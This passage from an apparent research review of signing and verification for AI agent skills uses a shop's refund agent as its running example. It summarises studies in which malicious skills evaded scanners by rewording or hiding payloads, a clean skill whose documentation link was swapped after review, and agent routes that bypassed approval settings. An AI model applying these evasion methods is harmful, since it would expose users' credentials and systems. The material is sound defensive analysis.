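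Zhou tested the design on five cooperating agents that made real calls to Claude models. Verifying the certificates took about 97 microseconds. The checks and records together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. The system detected all seven attacks, including an added tool, altered tool code and a tampered log. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs with 630 tool calls, but a sample this size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.3% of runs.

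Zhou designed both the attacks and the defences, so the result shows that the checks work as intended, but not that they would resist an attacker who looks for a way around them. In one attack, an agent certified for Claude Sonnet 4 used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system detected the change because the model names differed. It would not have detected a provider that sent a cheaper model's answers under the certified name.

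For that case, Zhou proposes re-running the model on recorded inputs and comparing the answers. But some models rarely give the same answer twice, even on their least random setting. Of nine models tested on that setting, the most consistent matched its own earlier text on 98.7% of characters on average, and the least consistent on 16.9%. With the best cut-off for this measure, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43%. Replay worked better on three open models in which Zhou had planted hidden behaviours. It flagged about 99% of the altered copies, because the planting had also changed their ordinary answers.

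The published procedure has two weak points. Zhou's formal rule permanently denies access after any change, but the verification steps compare only the current tools and don't revoke the certificate after a mismatch, so an agent that dropped the added tool would pass again. The comparison also depends on an accurate list of tools. In a privacy-preserving version of the design, the agent computes the digest itself, so a compromised agent could use the old list. In the shop, the gateway that forwards tool calls should compile the list.

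### When the payment tool changes behind its interface

For a tool with public source code, the digest in the certificate covers the code. For a closed tool, it covers only the name, version and interface, as Zhou acknowledges. The refund agent's payment tool is closed and runs on the provider's server.

| What the payment provider does | Digest | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds an optional field for the currency | Changes | Refunds stop until the shop issues a new certificate |
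| Corrects a bug and raises the version number | Changes | Refunds stop until the shop issues a new certificate |
| Starts reading amounts as dollars instead of cents | Stays the same | A 50-dollar refund, sent as 5,000, pays out 5,000 dollars |
| Starts copying customers' details to another company | Stays the same | Refunds continue |

So the rule interrupts the agent for harmless changes that the provider announces, but allows harmful changes that the provider doesn't announce. The 200-dollar cap doesn't help in the third case, because the harness treats the payment as 50 dollars. Zhou's list of what the digest covers for closed tools also omits the description that the model reads, so the shop would have to lock that separately.

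Replay, which Zhou suggests could detect such changes through the agent's behaviour, would work poorly for payments. If the replay reuses the tool's recorded response, the model receives the same text as before, so its answer should not change. If the replay calls the tool again, it may pay the customer twice. The shop would do better to compare its bank statement with the refunds the agent requested, and to send a small test refund every morning.

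Zhou also proposes issuing fewer certificates by letting one cover a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. A new release within the range then loads without approval, which the certificate was meant to prevent.

### Human approval until someone verifies the skill

A certificate treats every tool and skill on its list as approved. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, instead treats a signed skill as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour. Until then, a person must approve every irreversible action, such as a refund, which the shop can't reverse on its own. If the agent handles 300 refunds a day and each approval takes half a minute, someone spends two and a half hours a day on approvals. Metere expects people in that position to approve everything without reading it, which is plausible, though he gives no figures.

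His answer is to give each skill a verification level that determines how often the harness asks:

| Level | Evidence | A refund that the skill declares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified (the default) | None | A person approves it |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared capabilities | Goes through automatically, with a record |
| Tested | The skill has also passed test runs with agents prompted to be destructive | Goes through automatically, with an added check during the session |
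| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | As for "tested" |

The harness fixes the levels before it reads any outside input, and the agent can't raise them. Loading a new skill requires a restart, and the agent needs approval to edit a loaded skill. Meta similarly closes the gap between check and use by loading each program once at start-up and resetting the virtual machine to change it. Loading only at start-up is simpler than checking repeatedly, but it rules out agents that find and install skills as they work.

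The step from "unverified" to "declared" is the least convincing. Metere objects that a signature doesn't show how a skill will behave, yet a skill becomes "declared" through another signature, from somebody who says they have read it. The second signature is better evidence than the publisher's only if the signer read the skill carefully. His rules also conflict on actions that a skill has not declared. One passage requires the harness to refuse them, and another lets it ask for approval. Refusal is safer for a program that pays out money.

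The test for the third level compares what changed in the world with the record of approved actions. In 27,000 simulated runs, it caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. The test program planted the faults itself, so these runs tested the comparison and not any particular skill. As Metere notes, the comparison checks only the type of action and its target, so paying the right customer 150 dollars instead of 50 would pass.

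Metere called the fourth level aspirational in May 2026. A follow-up from the same month, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), works through an example. Its first step caught a script that did more than its skill declared, which a human review had missed. A solver then showed that no session of up to 100 tool calls could break the rule, though this result does not cover longer sessions. The harness checked the solver's evidence again at start-up.

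The shop can vary its oversight by the size of the refund. Metere's payment capability includes an amount, so the refund skill could declare payments of up to 50 dollars and leave larger ones to a person.

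## Experiments on malicious skills that pass checks

NVIDIA scans a skill before signing it, and in Metere's scheme somebody examines the skill before vouching for it. If the check misses a problem, the signature protects the bad skill from alteration as it would a good one. Several teams have tested how often checks could miss problems, mostly by trying to get malicious skills past scanners. A scanner is a program that reads a skill's files and returns a verdict by matching known suspicious patterns, using a language model, or both.

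### Disguising known malicious skills

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested eight scanners in *Cloak and Detonate*. They took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of the ClawHub registry, each matching published lists of known malicious publishers, skill names or files, and disguised them in two ways. The first reworded or rearranged whatever a scanner would recognise. The second kept the harmful part where the scanner doesn't look and had the agent restore it when running the skill. They counted a disguise as successful only if a scanner had flagged the original skill and then passed the disguised copy.

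Hiding the harmful part worked more than 90% of the time against every scanner. Rewording worked more than 80% of the time against five of the six scanners that the team ran on the full collection, and 68% against the sixth. Cisco's scanner, which can add a language model's judgment to its rules, passed 96% of the reworded skills. That figure is less reliable because the team ran this scanner on a random 100 skills, and it initially produced only 44 serious findings.

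The researchers in these experiments could read each scanner's rules and try again until a skill passed, and real attackers can do the same because the scanners are open source. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that malicious skills got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by skills.sh. Three of the four skills took less than an hour's work. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), Saha, Faghih and Feizi changed only the wording of the instruction file. Their malicious skills avoided a blocking verdict in a replica of ClawHub's checks in 36.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the wording strategy.

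A signature would not have changed any of these results, because the attacker writes and disguises the skill and can then sign it. Ji and colleagues suggest comparing the skill's digest with that of the scanned version before every run, much as Shen and colleagues' loader does. This would not help against rewording. It would detect a hidden part that the agent restores into the skill's folder, but possibly only before the second run, because the agent restores it during the first.

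### Running the skill and watching

A disguised skill must still act to do harm, so Ji and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which an agent runs the suspicious skill while a monitor records its interactions with the operating system. When the skill tries to read a password file, the sandbox supplies a labelled dummy and tracks where the label goes. The skill fails if the dummy would be sent to an unapproved internet address, if it writes outside the permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, the sandbox has the agent carry those out too.

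The sandbox had a detection rate of 97% on a synthetic benchmark of 150 malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguises, and 87% on 622 real malicious skills. The table compares the sandbox with Cisco's scanner and with asking a language model whether the skill is malicious.

| Method | Real skills, original | Real skills, reworded | Real skills, harmful part hidden | False alarms on benign synthetic skills |
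| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| Asking a model | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% |
| Sandbox | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2.0% |

Cisco's scanner outperformed the sandbox on the original skills, so there is good reason to use both. The scanner's sharp drop in performance on the reworded skills is close to a worst case, because the researchers tuned the rewording against it.

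The 87% may somewhat overstate the sandbox's detection rate. The team began with 703 real skills and left out 81 whose harm it couldn't reproduce in the sandbox. If the sandbox had missed all 81, its rate would have been about 77%. In most of the misses among the other 622, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. These misses are worrying for the refund agent because the test agent ran on a DeepSeek model, and the shop's commercial model might follow an instruction that DeepSeek ignored.

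The sandbox also checks only for certain kinds of harm. It would probably pass a refund skill that tells the agent to approve claims from upset customers, because the agent would use only its normal payment tool, with no stolen password or stray file.

The sandbox's operator could sign each verdict together with the digest of the skill's folder. A sandbox run takes about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner, but that is practical for an organization with only a few skills.

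### How much a pass is worth

What a signed "passed" verdict is worth depends on how common malicious skills are to begin with. The security company ESET found over 3,000 among nearly 900,000, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026), or roughly one in 300. Take 30,000 skills at that rate, 100 of them malicious, and assume that every attacker rewords. Applying the detection rates above, and each method's false-alarm rate for reworded skills, gives:

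| Check | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged | Chance that a skill which passed is malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 in 300 |
| Cisco's scanner | 10 | 598 | About 1 in 330 |
| Sandbox | 84 | 1,196 | About 1 in 1,800 |

So if attackers have studied the scanner, the shop learns almost nothing from a pass. A skill that passes the sandbox carries about a sixth of the risk, but somebody has to review the more than a thousand benign skills that the sandbox flagged. These numbers are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only 50 benign skills in each form, and ESET's count can't include malicious skills it failed to detect.

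### A benchmark in which every generated attack works

Scanner results also depend on which malicious skills a researcher collects. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by producing many kinds of malicious skills and confirming that they work. A program generated candidates for 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and place of insertion. A real coding agent then ran each candidate in a sandbox. A candidate entered the benchmark only if the system-call record and a language-model judge confirmed the intended harm. Failed candidates went back to the generator with feedback.

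The result is 3,214 confirmed skills. Attacks through code passed confirmation 94.5% of the time, and attacks through written instructions 75.8%. The team added 703 real skills, 27 samples for checking that the tools run, and 4,000 benign skills for comparison. The real skills in the sandbox test came from this set.

The 703 real skills were much alike. About 86% told the agent to install a fake prerequisite, and 81% came from just two accounts. This helps explain why Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the real skills that Ji and colleagues used but only 64% of the synthetic ones, since a scanner that recognises one large campaign will score well on a sample made up mostly of that campaign's skills. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of 12 tools, VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, ranked near the bottom on the whole benchmark but at the top on the real skills alone. Its detection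 rate differed by 66 percentage points between samples.

The strongest tool built for skills caught 98.4% of attacks through code but did far worse on attacks through instructions. Some tools designed for other purposes were close to useless on skills, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign ones. The benchmark is biased because it includes only generated attacks that worked on the agent used to test them, so it leaves out attacks that failed on that agent but would work on another.

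A signature could have helped a little here. Once somebody identifies one of the two accounts as malicious, a verifier can reject everything that account signed, including copies on other marketplaces that no longer show the original account name. Signing would not have protected the first victims, and the attacker can open a third account.

### From a skill's text to the agent's actions

A malicious skill that passes the checks still has to make the agent do something. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, studied this step in 11 open-source agents. They traced how text from a skill can reach a sensitive operation in each agent, such as running a command or reading a file, then wrote test skills with a unique marker. They found 104 flaws, counting only those where the marker reached the operation and they could observe the harm.

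The researchers also pasted the text of the same skills into ordinary user messages, and only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. One reason may be that agent programs present installed skills as guidance. OpenClaw, for example, has the model read a matching skill and follow it. But the comparison is somewhat biased towards skills, because all 104 attacks had already worked once as installed skills and agents don't behave the same way every time.

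The main tests let agents act without asking anyone. For the eight agents with configurable approval, the team repeated the applicable attacks under the strictest usable settings:

| Agent | Worked without approval | Still worked | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 | The settings didn't cover file tools, and one route for running commands skipped the check |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 | |
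| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 | A file search started a command outside the rule |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 | The program never loaded the administrator's "deny" rules |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 | A search started a program outside the check |
| Cline | 7 | 0 | |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 | The rule covered writing files but not reading them |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 | |

That leaves 31 of 89. Of the other 58, the logs showed an explicit block in 40, and in 18 the attack didn't happen that time, so the true number of survivors could be higher. The deny rules in the Kimi case would have had no effect even if an administrator had signed them, like the policies in the earlier sections, and delivered them through a perfect update system.

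To see whether ordinary skills use the same routes, the researchers collected 694 real skill files from public marketplaces and official repositories. They could derive usable markers, such as file names and web addresses, from 633. They installed each of these on every compatible agent, for 2,963 runs in all, and 743 runs (25.1%) sent text from the skill along a vulnerable route. This figure doesn't measure how many skills are dangerous, because it can include skills working as intended. For example, a run could count if the refund skill tells the agent to run `check_receipt.py` and the agent runs it.

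For the last test, the team made altered copies of 15 of these skills. In each copy, it replaced an existing reference, such as the address of a service or installer, with one it controlled. Ten of the copies differed from the originals by no more than two lines. The agents acted on the altered references in all 15 cases: seven on OpenClaw, five on Cline and three on Pochi. In one case, the agent sent a full set of credentials to the researchers' server, and in several others it downloaded an installer from there. These results don't give a success rate, because the team chose skills with suitable addresses and reported only the copies it completed.

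Signing would have made the biggest difference in this test. If the original authors had signed their skills and the agents had checked the signatures, every altered copy would have failed the check. But Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with malicious authors, who could sign a skill containing the bad address themselves.

Wang and colleagues found that when agents took a skill's origin into account, they used it to let the skill do more. For example, an OpenClaw setting automatically trusts programs inside installed skills. A harness that treated a valid signature the same way would give a malicious signer extra permissions.

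### A clean skill whose link changed

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested the whole sequence on the public. It built a skill called `brand-landingpage`, described as a way to make a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, where it was accepted after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

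The skill had the agent set up Stitch by following documentation at an outside address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that had the agent download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

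AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism about the number, which nobody outside the company has confirmed and which appeared in a write-up that ended by promoting AIR's own skill marketplace. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* that by September the company had raised 50 million dollars and was selling a firewall for agents. The method is better supported than the number. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the traces on GitHub and found the skill still there three months later. He found no malicious line in it. Only the address in the setup instructions was wrong, and he notes that the instructions are what a good author would write for a new and changing tool.

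A signature wouldn't have changed this result either, because the folder stayed the same, as with the refund skill's link to the returns page. A signature from the marketplace might have made the skill look more trustworthy. The skill would probably have passed even a sandbox test on the day of the review, when the page was still genuine. The shop could have stopped the attack by applying its signature rules to whatever the agent installs. If the harness accepts only packages whose provenance names an expected repository, it won't run an unsigned script from a web page, whoever wrote the instruction to fetch it.

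Hoppe thinks that someone who doesn't already know the address of Google's tool has no chance of noticing the wrong one. That seems too strong, since a reviewer could look up the right address in a minute. But the reviewer would have to think of doing so, and the marketplace accepted the skill.

### Attack rates, trained users and enforced policies

None of these experiments measured how often real attacks succeed, because each started partway through an attack. Ji and colleagues began with skills that detectors already knew, and Wang and colleagues installed the skills themselves. A real attack also needs people to find the skill and agents to choose it. The percentages from different tests can't be multiplied together, because each comes from its own sample. Saha and colleagues tested how agents choose by offering them a skill alongside a copy that did the same job but had a reworded description.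 Agents picked the reworded version in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Rewording wouldn't work on a harness that offers the model only skills from approved signers, because the attacker's version wouldn't be among them.

The experiments also provide little evidence about trained users. AIR aimed its advertisement at people without a technical background, and no one was watching during the laboratory tests. A finance clerk who has learned to question installation requests might stop some of these attacks, but she might also start clicking through requests after seeing dozens in a day, as Metere expects.

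The third gap, and the most important one for signing, is enforced policies. Wang and colleagues tested approval settings, but 10 of their 11 agents ran without a sandbox, and none of the teams tested a server that loads only skills signed by named parties. The judgments here about what a signature would have changed are therefore deductions from how signatures work. They are fairly safe where a file was edited after signing. These experiments didn't measure how many attacks a signing rule would prevent in a working company, where staff add exceptions and new signers under time pressure.

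## How much is signed and verified in practice

A signing rule protects the shop only if its suppliers sign their files and its own server checks the signatures. Researchers can count signatures fairly easily, because the large registries are public. Checks happen on private machines and rarely leave a public trace, so the evidence on them is thinner and comes partly from interviews.

### Four registries up to 2023

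Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures on material published between 2015 and 2023. They left out packages with fewer than five versions, and on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, they checked a random sample. Their figures for 2023 were:

| Registry | What a maintainer signs | Signed | Valid, among those signed | Registry's policy |
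| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | Required since 2005 |
| Docker Hub (packaged programs called container images) | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% | Optional, with a built-in signing tool |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | Played down from 2018, dropped in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face | Individual changes to a model's files | 0.1% | 23.9% | None |

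Nearly all the faulty signatures on Maven Central and PyPI had a public key that was expired, missing or revoked. Maven Central did somewhat better than the table suggests, because Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a key as expired if its expiry date had passed when they took the measurement. Maintainers had made most of the signatures with expired keys before that date. They made the other 16.8% after the key had expired, so those signatures were never valid.

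The Hugging Face row matters most for AI agents. Maintainers there signed about 1,240 of two million changes in 2023, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one valid signature per 6,800 changes. Each signature covered a single change, not the whole model. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders can't check the signatures themselves and have to rely on the site's "verified" mark. The count predates the OMS format, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalogue, but that is little evidence of how much is signed on Hugging Face, which already hosted more than 590,000 models in April 2024.

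Schorlemmer and colleagues also compared signing rates before and after particular events to find what had changed maintainers' behaviour. Registry policy had the clearest effect on how many people signed. PyPI's rate fell after the site removed features that encouraged signing, and Docker Hub's rose after an update that showed users more about each image. Signature quality depended on the tools. Docker Hub had no faulty signatures because its tool won't upload one.

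Attacks had no visible effect on signing rates. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced over 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there didn't increase until about nine months later, after the update. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020 and the US government measures that followed it didn't raise signing rates either.

Outside Maven Central, a package was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier version had one. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the hard part. That is plausible, but some maintainers may just be inclined to sign everything. Comparing the four registries also assumes that people use them in similar ways, which is doubtful for Java companies and hobbyists who share models.

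### Provenance since 2024

PyPI (2024) found that neither it nor its users could verify many of the old signatures. It replaced them with Sigstore attestations and refuses an upload if the attestation fails the check. Many projects get attestations automatically through trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a project's registered release workflow, so the project doesn't need a stored password or token. Projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default, as Sigstore explained when the feature launched.

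The default seems to have increased signing. According to PyPI (2025), 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, compared with 0.2% that included the old signatures in 2023. More than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded in 2025.

Other counts from 2026 look very different. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations or similar publishing records on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

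These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. PyPI counted the files uploaded in one year, and busy projects with automated releases upload far more files than others. Solarin and colleagues counted each package once, by its latest release, including packages last updated before provenance existed. Santos-Grueiro counted only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one of his samples, half of the popular candidates met that condition, but only 14% of the random ones did.

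If the shop's harness used 40 popular npm packages, perhaps 20 would carry provenance. A server that refused the others couldn't install the harness, so the shop would have to write its rule package by package.

In one study, provenance also added little to independent checking. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from public source code and compared the results with the published files, ignoring differences that don't affect the code. On npm, they got a match for about 53% of packages with provenance and 27% of packages without it. They then rebuilt the packages with provenance again, this time ignoring it and working out the source commit from clues such as version tags. The match rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from the habits of the projects that adopt provenance, such as tidier builds.

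They also found provenance records that name the wrong commit. Some release workflows commit a new version number before publishing, but the provenance names the earlier commit that started the workflow. The shop's server uses the named commit to look up the code review, so it could find a genuine review of code that differs slightly from what was published.

### Who checks

PyPI rejects broken attestations at upload, but this doesn't protect a user whose copy comes from an altered mirror unless the user checks it again. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes verification as something a user can do after downloading a package, so it is easy to skip. None of these sources gives the share of installations in which anything is verified.

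The nearest thing to a count comes from pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. Since November 2025 it has had an optional setting that refuses a version with weaker publishing evidence than an earlier version of the same package, such as a release without provenance when earlier ones had it. This test is looser than the shop's because it doesn't require a particular repository or workflow. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn the setting on. He doesn't say how many repositories use pnpm, and his count excludes private ones, so it shows that some people check but not what share of them do.

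His tests also suggest why more people don't turn the setting on. With it on, pnpm 10 couldn't install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, or of 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, version 6.3.1 of the semver package, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, without provenance, for people on an older version, so pnpm treated it as a possible takeover.

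Users respond by adding exceptions, and about 37% of the repositories exempt at least some releases. Of these, 994 exempt that exact version of semver, which is reasonable, but 290 exempt whole packages, which would also let in malicious releases of those packages.

Stricter checks on the signer's identity raise more alerts. A Sigstore certificate names the workflow and the branch or tag it ran from, so the name changes whenever a project releases from a new tag. Santos-Grueiro found that a rule requiring the full name to stay the same would raise an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore signatures. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%. The shop could accept any tag for the payment library but still require the same repository and workflow, which would give it most of the protection with far fewer alerts.

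### What practitioners say

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) reports interviews with 18 practitioners from 13 organisations, all in companies with security products or on a company's security team. They described signing at nearly every stage of their work and checking at few of them:

| Stage | Interviewees who sign | Interviewees who verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
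| Source code from their own staff | 14 | 4, before the build |
| Output of the build | 14 | 2, before deployment |
| Finished product | 18 | Up to the customers |
| Other people's components | 6, after their own review | 3 |

Many of the interviewees contribute to supply-chain security projects, and the first invitations went to a committee connected with in-toto, so verification is probably rarer among ordinary companies.

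Interviewees gave several reasons for the gap. Most thought a signature from an unknown open-source maintainer doesn't establish trust, so they scan components, rebuild them from source or keep their own reviewed copies. They also said these components are rarely signed. Customers don't press for verification, and one vendor knew of no customer who verified the signatures on its images. Inside companies, signing can be a formality. One interviewee, whose team signs its code changes, said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

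This is a fair objection to signing without a list of expected signers. It is weaker in the refund example, where the shop decides in advance which repository the payment library should come from. The interviewees who found policies hard to write were describing the work of making such decisions.

Key management was the most common obstacle to signing, named by 10 of the 18 interviewees, and several hoped that keyless signing would remove it. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this hope in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, using 17 interviews about Sigstore. The two studies seem to draw on almost the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The participants' jobs and years of experience match, and both teams report 506 coded notes.

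Thirteen of the 17 interviewees worked in organisations that used Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use, and one said that signing and verifying each took a single command. Six raised problems with the transparency log, mainly that a public log could expose private details and that it doesn't suit networks cut off from the internet. Six complained about speed or limits on the number of signatures, and six about thin documentation. Companies can avoid the public log and the signature limits by running their own Sigstore service, but only two interviewees had managed to set one up.

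Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, studied about 3,900 problem reports that users of Sigstore and four similar tools filed on GitHub between November 2021 and November 2025. Many were about the command-line programs, policy configuration, and verification. The number of reports fell over time for several tools and rose for one. The researchers conclude that these tools relieve people of handling keys but make other parts of the work harder. The reports can't be used to estimate how common each difficulty is, because people who gave up early probably filed nothing. Still, like the alerts in Santos-Grueiro's tests, they suggest that deciding what to accept is a weak spot.

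### ClawHub after the boom

Skills are newer than packages, and their registries have grown too fast for anyone to review. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, nearly doubled from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 on June 22. Of the skills listed in June, 63% dated from March and April. Growth then slowed, and the registry had 68,096 skills in mid-July.

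Nobody seems to have published a signing rate for skills. Xiong and Zhang say the record for each ClawHub skill includes the owner, version, scanner results and a list of files with their digests, but they mention no signature. Those digests would reveal a damaged download but not tampering by someone who controls the registry. NVIDIA's 110 signed skills are very few compared with the number on ClawHub.

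In the registry, 99.8% of skill listings name an owner and 99.5% carry at least one automated review result. Far fewer show signs of human attention. About 78% have neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% have any comment. Stars and comments are an imperfect measure of whether anyone read a skill, because people can read one without leaving either, or star one without reading it.

Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% show signs of using a sensitive capability, most often running commands or reaching the network. Their detector looks first for a declared permission, then for phrases or code in the text that suggest the capability. Only 450 of its 153,986 matches came from declarations. The text search surely produced some false matches, but the difference is so large that most skills on ClawHub evidently don't declare what they need. That is a practical problem for Metere's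 levels and for Shen and colleagues' loader, which both compare a skill's behaviour or permissions with its declarations.

### How many skills are malicious

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 98,380 skills collected from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026. It counted a skill as malicious if it did something harmful, such as stealing passwords or running code from an outside server, and the way it was written suggested intent rather than a mistake. The researchers searched for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers examined those and confirmed that 157 were malicious. The registries removed all 157.

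*MalSkills* reports a larger search of 150,108 skills from seven registries. Its detector combines fixed rules with a language model. It flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. The researchers had reported these to the registries but were still waiting for confirmation.

Other published numbers are far higher:

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share of skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
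| Liu and colleagues | Harmful behaviour seen in a test run, judged intentional by reviewers | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Flagged by a detector and confirmed by reviewers | 0.27% |
| ESET's search of nearly 900,000 skills | Malicious skills, according to the company | About 0.33% |
| Xiong and Zhang | Flagged by all three of ClawHub's scanners | 0.7% |
| Cisco's scanner, as cited by Liu and colleagues | Rated "critical" by the scanner | 10.7% |
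| An earlier study, also cited by Liu and colleagues | Contains a potentially risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Xiong and Zhang | Flagged by at least one of the three scanners | 39% |

Differences in definition account for most of the range. A skill that reads a password from the computer's settings may be stealing it or may need it to log in, and a count of risky patterns includes both. One of ClawHub's scanners, which uses a language model, rated 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious". Xiong and Zhang also had two people judge a sample of 180 skills, and these reviewers used "flag" for any concern that deserved a human look, including risks to privacy or money. Quoting the 39% as the share of malicious skills would overstate that share by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

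The low figures, by contrast, can miss malicious skills, because reviewers looked only at those a filter had picked out. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns. If one in a thousand of those were malicious, the total would rise from 157 to about 250. Their test runs also lasted at most 60 seconds, so they would have missed a skill that waited longer before doing harm.

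A single campaign can also shift the result. One attacker was responsible for 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and without that attacker the rate would have been about 0.07%. The search date matters too, because registries delete malicious skills once someone reports them.

The rates in the table count every skill equally, but a user's risk depends on which ones people install. On ClawHub, the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of the downloads, and half of all skills had 515 downloads or fewer. A malicious skill in the top tenth could do far more damage than one that few people download.

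### Required or only advised

Official documents mostly call for the protection that signing gives without specifying a method. NIST's 2022 *Secure Software Development Framework* recommends that producers give customers a way to check the integrity of a release. Its examples include publishing digests on a secure website and signing code through an established certification authority, but it doesn't require any particular method. The framework is guidance, although a customer can write it into a contract.

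The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell products with software in the EU, and its main duties apply from December 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect programs and configuration from unauthorised changes and to distribute updates securely. It doesn't mention digital signatures, though it would be hard to distribute updates securely without them. The law probably doesn't cover the shop's harness, because the shop built it for its own use, but it would cover a company that sells a finished refund agent to other shops.

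In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *AI Data Security*. It recommends digital signatures on data used to train and run AI systems, with a new signature for each revision. The guidance is not legally binding.

Rules of this kind have had little effect on signing so far. The interviewees in the industry study said that standards and regulations had not directly led their organisations to sign, although they had encouraged other measures, such as lists of a product's components. Direct requirements from registries and platforms have had more effect. Maven Central rejects most unsigned packages, and one interviewee said his company signed its programs largely because some platforms would otherwise block them.

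### What counting cannot show

A high signing rate doesn't mean that signatures have stopped any attacks. The 97% rate on Maven Central doesn't protect a user who never checks the signatures. Signing may also prevent attacks without any registry recording it, because an attacker who sees that a package always has provenance may choose an easier target.

Santos-Grueiro tested pnpm's setting on 41 malicious releases, reconstructed from 12 incidents in which attackers had used stolen passwords or publishing tokens. The setting would have flagged 17 of them. The other 24 were releases of packages that had no earlier provenance or similar evidence to compare with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 through by adding their own evidence, since the setting doesn't check whose evidence it is. The shop's stricter rule would have rejected provenance from an unexpected repository.

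A wider count had a similar result. Among 1,654 npm packages that attackers had taken over, 17.5% had earlier evidence. That share is uncertain (plausible range 6.5% to 43.9%) because two campaigns accounted for about half of those packages. In 46 of the 1,654, attackers published through the project's own trusted workflow, so the malicious versions carried the usual evidence.

A much simpler rule, refusing any release less than a day old, did better in the replay. It would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases, signed or not, because they had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The rule works only if someone else finds the problem within the day. It would also delay urgent security fixes unless the organization made an exception for them.

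## Incidents in which signing keys were exposed

Counting signatures doesn't reveal when an unauthorized person has obtained a genuine key. Those cases become public one at a time, through reports by the companies involved and by journalists. A well-documented incident shows that a failure can happen and how long recovery took. It can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many companies had the same weakness without an incident, or had a similar incident and didn't disclose it.

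In March 2026, criminals planted code in Trivy, a widely used security scanner, to steal passwords and keys. The Hacker News reported that the security company GitGuardian had found 474 public repositories that ran the malicious code. The article could name only two organisations that had confirmed a compromise. The gap between these figures is only a rough guide to the number of unconfirmed break-ins, because one organisation may own several of the repositories, some repositories probably held nothing worth stealing, and the count leaves out private repositories.

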